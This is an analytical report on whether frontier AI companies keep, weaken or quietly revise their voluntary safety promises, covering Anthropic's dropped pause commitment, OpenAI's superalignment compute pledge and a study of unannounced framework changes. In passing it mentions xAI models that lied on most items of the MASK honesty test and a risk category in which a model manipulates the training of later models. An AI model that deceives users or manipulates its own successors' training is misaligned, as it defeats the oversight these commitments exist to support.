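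Competitors answered within hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These endorsements committed them to little, since none of the three had to say how much slower their company would go. Altman's was the most specific, because he said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators ("we will do the same", as quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026)). Days earlier, OpenAI had promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and said it would argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

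Others resisted. Huamani reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said each company should make sure its own technology was safe, and that companies had the incentive to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but objected to leaving control to a handful of companies.

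In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead for longer. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That test is too strict, because a sincere company may still refuse to slow down alone. A better test is whether the leader accepts limits that would slow it more than its competitors.

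The first joint result was mild. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, saying the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

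On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further on its own by delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

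The waiting period partly answers Karpf, because a rule about models that advance the frontier mostly affects whoever is ahead. But it lasts only 14 days, which would be about 12% of the cycle if Anthropic trained such a model every four months, and its researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic also decides which models count. Its competitors can't check directly whether it waits, but the embedded evaluators, who have started work, could tell them if Anthropic allows it.

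## Promises and whether they were kept

Anthropic's waiting period is too new to judge, but some of the public safety promises that AI companies began making in 2023 are now old enough. A promise constrains a company only if the company would lose something by breaking it. A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it before it comes due, so what it would lose by rewriting matters just as much.

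### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

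The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this commitment's three indicators, or eight passes out of a possible 48, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no document from the company showing that it had kept the promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security to potential thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not mainly developers of large models. Apple signed less than six months before the cutoff.

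A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Some indicators are vague, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A company could also earn a point for something it was already doing. OpenAI had outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would use outside testers.

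To find out whether the promises changed anything, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, and what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done. It would help if the reports named outsiders who could contradict them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* does this by listing the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR among the organizations that have tested its models.

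### What the frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%.

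These scores measure what companies promised, not what they did. They still matter here because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise that is too vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one and then continuing development.

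The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index used 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table compares the two sets of results for the nine companies in the index.

| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
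| Meta | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | No framework, despite promising one |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No framework, and no promise of one |
| xAI | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework, and no promise of one |
| Mistral | F | No framework, despite promising one |

Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking with 24%. They disclosed this connection. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

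The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic still got the same overall grade as six months earlier and stayed in first place. The index covers much more than promises to pause, but a company that watched only its letter grade would have concluded that dropping such a promise carried no penalty.

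### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic later called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

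The promise always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

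On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the promise. The main changes were:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current models | Requirements for the next level only |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
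| Models that could do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No requirement at this level |
| Safety goals | Broad standards, some of them undefined | A public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports mainly on individual models | Regular risk reports, including on some unreleased models |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also added a category of danger in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how the company trains or uses later models.

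As far as outsiders know, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause for any model, so it never strictly broke the promise. Anyone tallying promises should count such cases separately. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and rewrites three before they come due. It has kept six of the seven promises that came due, or 86%, but only 60% of those people originally relied on.

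### Two explanations for dropping it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave a similar official justification and added that a company that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

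Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and helped invent such policies in 2023, put more weight on flaws in the old design. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required security strong enough to stop a hostile government. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without stopping development, possibly for years.

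Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

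Karnofsky's third argument was about what he called a grey zone. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this situation to look alarmist, and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and hire.

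If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to restore a firm promise once its rivals accept the same one, whereas if the design was at fault, it should stay wary of firm promises even then. The joint limits on the pace of development that Amodei has called for may eventually test this, because a binding agreement would remove Kaplan's objection but not all of Karnofsky's.

The argument about distorted assessments is a serious one, because a penalty for finding danger gives a company a reason not to find it. But the penalty also gave people a reason to believe the promise, since without it a company can report a high risk and carry on. Outsiders can check whether the trade was worthwhile by comparing Anthropic's risk assessments from before and after February 2026. If Karnofsky is right, the later ones should contain admissions that the company previously would have had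 strong reasons to avoid.

### How outsiders judged version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

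They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would get much less attention. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more in place of what it removed, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They pointed out that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

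Others were harsher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She had long thought the policy paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots already do. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore the promise.

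Gallagher reports that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted the outcome in July 2024. They wrote that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate promises that hurt returns. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also accused OpenAI of breaking California's law.

A charitable reader would say that Anthropic admitted early and publicly that it could not keep a promise. A skeptic would say that it benefited from the promise's effect on its reputation for 29 months, then withdrew the promise when it was about to become expensive. Karnofsky's account partly supports both views. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he wanted to make the change before the last possible moment because a late change would look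 worse. Internal estimates of when the next threshold would arrive, and what a pause would cost, would show how much financial concerns influenced the timing.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made a promise in July 2023 that sounded easier to measure. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It set up a team to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike.

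Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

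That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the promise. The company replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. In August, Altman publicly repeated the figure as at least 20% of computing resources for company-wide safety efforts.

OpenAI's original announcement gives that reply some support. In it, OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem rather than strictly to the team, and said many other teams would contribute. But the problem it named was aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could also include filtering ordinary chatbot answers, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

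Altman's version promised more computing power, but for a much looser purpose. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth. Twenty percent of what it had secured at the start would be 20 units, or 2.5% of its fourth-year capacity. Twenty percent of all its resources that year would be 160 units.

No outsider can check either version, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it uses for safety or what it counts as safety. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue in 2024 that it still had time. OpenAI's records of how it divided its chips and which requests it refused would show whether it ever planned to reach the figure. The reports from inside the team are good evidence that the team did not get 20%, but weaker evidence about the rest of the company, which team members may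 not have been able to see.

Because the promise failed, OpenAI lost a respected research leader, whom Anthropic hired within weeks, and had to answer to senators. But it could still raise money. In October 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

### Google, xAI and the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish frameworks. Six still had none when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Those six clearly failed to deliver, since a framework is useful to outsiders only if they can read it.

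xAI published a draft that month, made up largely of placeholders, and a full version in August. In the full version, it said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, as Gallagher reports. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%.

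Stelling and colleagues add that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had already exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI also released that model without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing results. It is hard to explain all of these lapses as oversights by a young company.

Google's record is less clear. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model in spring 2025, and the first version had little detail. Google had also promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026, it released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model Google said it was running on.

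A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, and then that Google had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model with its own report. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public used the new model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google may still have run every test it promised and only published the results late, and dated test records would show whether it did.

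### Who made Anthropic pay

If promises bind a company, somebody should have punished Anthropic after February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause. Customers apparently didn't, since Anthropic's revenue rose quickly in the following weeks. But its fight with the Pentagon peaked in the same week as the revision, and the sales it gained from the fight would have hidden any it lost over the revision. Customers who cared about a promise to pause also had no obvious alternative, because the three largest American competitors had weakened theirs too.

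There is little public evidence that staff punished the company either. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is a poor example because he joined Anthropic after it dropped the promise. A rise in departures or rejected job offers in March and April would be better evidence, but only Anthropic has those figures.

Some investors objected. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to delay its share sale until it had addressed concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The SOC Investment Group, which presses companies on behalf of shareholders, also urged caution. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

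The most prominent attack came on November 18, the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says it timed the announcement ahead of the share sale, so investors were clearly one of the intended audiences.

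The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), they also included people who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. People who disagree about almost everything else are unlikely to share a single motive, so the statement is harder to dismiss as one faction's campaign. But several signers run technology companies, and most had very little to lose by signing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute had graded Anthropic the best of nine companies that summer, which is consistent with believing that Anthropic is still not safe.

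The statement says Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges. That describes version 3.0 poorly, because Anthropic announced the change and its executives defended it in the press. The accusation may fit smaller edits better.

Any effect on the share sale is hard to see. That doesn't show that investors ignored the statement, since banks usually collect most orders for new shares before the last day, and the earlier objections had been public for weeks. But if dropping the promise lowered what investors would pay, it didn't lower it enough to stop Anthropic from completing a record offering.

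Anthropic faced no legal penalty either, because California lets companies weaken their frameworks as long as they publish a justification. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic had written a separate, much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. By Gallagher's account, the detailed promises were in the other document, which California could not enforce.

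So the main penalty was criticism, along with an unmeasured loss of trust that may still matter the next time Anthropic makes a promise. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This voluntary pause came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Sympathetic readers will take it as proof that the promise was never needed, while critics will answer that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes and that this one began 12 days after the statement.

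### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary safety promises for longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American chemical trade association started a program called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and other matters.

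In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the government. From 1987 to 1996, members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that such programs are hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation without doing what the program requires.

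Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program and found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16%. But their companion study found that membership reduced industrial accidents by roughly two thirds. The results may differ because accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

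If AI companies behave similarly, they should keep promises that also protect them, such as guarding model weights from thieves, more reliably than promises that mainly protect the public, such as pausing. One program in one industry is limited evidence, though. Chemical companies also joined a common program, while AI companies write their own promises and can compete on them. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required every plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had promised anything. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI companies, so Wang and colleagues had to search company websites.

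### Can a breakable promise still be useful?

Karnofsky replies that critics misunderstand what the promises were for. He says he never expected the promises to bring about a large voluntary pause. He wanted them to be a "forcing function" that pushes a company to do difficult safety work in time because failing would be embarrassing. A promise can do this without being unbreakable, as long as failing would cause some embarrassment.

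Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers built filters for this, and he says they prioritized the work largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the filters into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and outside companies that sell access to Claude had to run the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky believes they cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's support, and that a good argument alone would not have persuaded them.

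He admits that it worked less well elsewhere. On security, staff disagreed about what the policy required, and he worries that it drew effort toward a few impressive measures and away from routine ones. The next targets were so far out of reach that they stopped motivating anyone. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he designed the Roadmap that way.

This account of how large organizations behave is plausible, and it explains how a promise can do some good even if outsiders are right not to rely on it. But Karnofsky is defending his own policy and has no comparison case. Anthropic might have built the same filters without the policy, since a weapons scandal would have badly damaged its business. He also isn't sure the filters were worth all the effort. His case would be stronger if companies with firm public targets had better filters than similar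 companies with vague targets.

But a forcing function depends on embarrassment, and each promise that a company drops without much penalty makes the next failure less embarrassing. Karnofsky would reply that managers and performance reviews matter more to staff than public criticism does, and that those still apply. Anthropic has said it will report whether it meets the Roadmap's goals, so outsiders will be able to check. If it meets the difficult ones on time, the threat of a pause was probably unnecessary. If it meets only the easy ones and keeps postponing the rest, the old promise probably had more effect than Karnofsky thought.

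## How companies announce or hide revisions

To check whether Anthropic meets its Roadmap goals, outsiders need to know when it changes them. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping the old wording of completed or substantially changed goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One completed goal was to build an in-house method of getting past its own filters that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to try. Readers can see that it was due on January 1, 2027 and that Anthropic finished it in October 2026.

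Safety frameworks are harder to follow, because each contains dozens of promises and companies sometimes rewrite the whole document. When a company publishes a new version, it usually also publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post, and many people will read only that. A material change to a published commitment is a silent revision if the company's account does not identify it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common silent revisions are.

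### How the study worked

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. These included files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected the companies' accounts of their revisions. Seven companies had published at least two numbered or dated versions, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A Claude model did the first round of coding.

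Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must", "may" or something in between. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then looked for new commitments. The comparison produced 710 entries, 173 of them new commitments.

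A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what happens after a given test result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if the company strengthened it in one way and weakened it in another.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. If so, Zhu counted the change as announced. If the company named the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change, Zhu counted it as partly announced. If nothing the company said would lead a reader to the change, Zhu counted it as silent.

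Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent. Then

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*.

Suppose Northlake makes 20 material changes to its framework, fully announces seven, partly announces seven and doesn't mention six. Its strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 13/20, or 65%. Its lenient rate, which counts only the six it didn't mention, is 6/20, or 30%.

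### How much companies left out

Northlake's figures are close to the real ones. Companies published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict rule and 30% under the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 79 | 56% | 15% |
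| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemized | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Itemized | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which made 88 material changes and published no account of any of them. It therefore has no rate, and a reader who looked only at the table might think Microsoft was the least open of the seven companies.

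The differences between companies are less certain than they look. Microsoft's 86% is 18 changes out of 21, with a margin of error from 65% to 95%. Under the strict rule, narrative accounts left out 70% of changes and itemized accounts left out 61%, but that gap could be due to chance, so Zhu could not show that the form of the account matters.

Longer explanations did not obviously disclose a larger share of the changes either. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and clearly announced 28 of its 86 changes. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate in the study. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

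The results also depend on what counts as one change. If a company says it has made a section that contained six promises less detailed, Zhu may count six changes. When Zhu instead counted each section once, and treated it as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which changes went unmentioned

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out new commitments, so it is not the share of all changes that made a framework weaker. Counting every new commitment as an improvement would lower the share to about 48%, but that would be too generous, since a new commitment may be trivial.

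Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings (70% versus 52% under the strict rule). This was true in seven of the eight revisions, although in four of those seven Zhu had four or fewer strengthenings to compare. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, where the company openly described several requirements in the changelog as less prescriptive than before.

Some of the edits look like this:

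| Company | Earlier version | Later version | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | No such footnote | A footnote says models derived from one below the "High" level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures | Nothing in its 12-item changelog |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | A promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing |
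| xAI, February to August 2025 | A commitment to have outsiders try to defeat its safeguards | A weaker commitment on who does the testing | No account |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every 12 months | "Adjusting the update cadence" |
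| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Quoted both phrases in its changelog |
| Not named by Zhu | A safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Not given |

OpenAI's footnote covers models made by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, giving a model extra training, or compressing it. A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. But extra training can give a model new abilities, so someone relying on the framework would want to know about the footnote. OpenAI did list the more controversial clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

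xAI made another telling edit in June 2026. It replaced its numerical limit on lying in the MASK test with a general criterion that includes "a margin of security". A model can't clearly fail that.

In nine cases, a company replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of these replacements fixed typos or links, but Meta's narrowed its policy. The February 2025 file, labeled version 1.1, covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available. By late March, the file still had that label but covered only models that exceeded them.

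### Marked-up versions

Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, which are copies of a document that mark every insertion and deletion. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, including all four since version 3.0.

Zhu tested how much a redline adds by tracing Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. The document contained 61 commitments, and Anthropic made five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. The redline marked all five, but in its prose summaries Anthropic left out one change and mentioned another without saying whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment.

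On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) described two changes in version 3.1 and said neither significantly altered the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic listed a third change, about how it uses staff feedback on risk reports, and said one of the first two involved "some substantive changes". These discrepancies are small, but they show why a reader shouldn't rely on a single summary.

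A redline marks a corrected comma and a dropped promise the same way, so readers still have to decide which edits matter. A company can also publish a redline and then play down the changes in it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard to cover theft by fewer kinds of insider, and called this a "minor revision". About a week later, it announced that it had applied that standard to a new model.

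Anthropic disclosed the edit in the changelog and explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the old standard because it was about to miss it. An internal security assessment from before the change would show whether the company already met the stricter version.

Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, the largest revision of its policy. The current policy promises that the changelog will record the differences between versions, but the entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post. Because 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a redline would have marked nearly every line and been hard to read. A table matching old promises to new ones would have worked better. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, but Zhu found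 no mention of several smaller promises that were also dropped, such as one to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.4 is a good model. In it, the company says that fully unredacted risk reports will now go to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and explains why. Readers can see what the rule was and how it changed without opening either version.

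A changelog is less useful if the old text is gone. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer available on the site that hosts it, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of what it changed against the earlier text.

### Concealment or poor record-keeping

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a large organization, specialists see their own part of the work and nobody sees all of it, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. This would explain why changelogs omit so many changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

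The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organization separates the formal structure it shows outsiders from what it does. Such an organization would advertise the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens. Zhu thinks this explanation better fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. But Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

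The lenient figures make deliberate concealment look less likely. If companies were hiding weakenings, they should have left them out altogether more often than strengthenings. But under the lenient rule, they didn't mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap comes almost entirely from vagueness, since companies partly announced 37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

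Google DeepMind may have chosen the vague word "sharpened" deliberately. It is an odd word for removing a number from a definition, and a careful writer might use it to avoid saying "loosened". But someone summarizing dozens of edits in a few lines will also write phrases like that without trying to mislead anyone, and the company may have made other definitions more precise in the same revision.

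Companies also announced some of their most damaging changes, including the end of Anthropic's promise to pause and Meta's new rule on high-risk models. A company that wanted to hide its revisions would have had the most reason to hide these, though it might have expected journalists to find them anyway. Medium-sized changes are a better test of whether a company hides revisions, because it could hope that nobody would notice them.

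Drafts of a changelog would be the best evidence of whether a company left something out deliberately. If an early draft listed a weakening and a lawyer or executive cut the line, the company concealed it. A mistake is more likely if nobody ever listed it. Outsiders can also test this by telling the company what it left out, since a company that had made an honest mistake would have little reason not to correct the changelog.

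### How far to trust the figures

Claude models did the first round of coding and all the later reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. This is awkward because Anthropic makes Claude and accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that the models favored Anthropic, and Zhu has published the coding so others can check it, but a few human coders would make the results more convincing.

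The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether a company had announced it. On that last question, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partly announced, but the lenient rate has changed more than the strict rate. After rechecking 249 disputed entries, Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies leave most changes at least partly unexplained is therefore fairly solid, but the 30% figure could change again if other people coded the entries.

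Some of Zhu's coding decisions are also debatable. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. But version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances, so another coder might say that Anthropic had narrowed the promise and moved it.

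The rate gives every change equal weight. A company that hid one important weakening and announced nine trivial ones would have a strict rate of 10%, lower than any company's in the study. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other documents, such as privacy policies, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. These findings cover only what the documents say, not what companies do. Microsoft may still discuss its framework every six months, and another company may have stopped keeping a promise it never edited.

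### Comparing two versions without help

A reader can repeat this study for one company in an afternoon, since the older versions that Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each.

1. Download both versions and keep copies, since companies sometimes replace or withdraw files. The Internet Archive often has older ones.
2. List the promises in the old version and find the counterpart of each in the new one, before reading the company's summary. A word processor can mark the differences after a light edit, but not usefully after a rewrite.
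3. For each promise, check whether a number, a deadline or an outside organization has disappeared, and whether "will" has become "may".
4. Look in the company's other policies before concluding that a promise has gone.
5. Read the company's account last, and note which changes it would have led you to.

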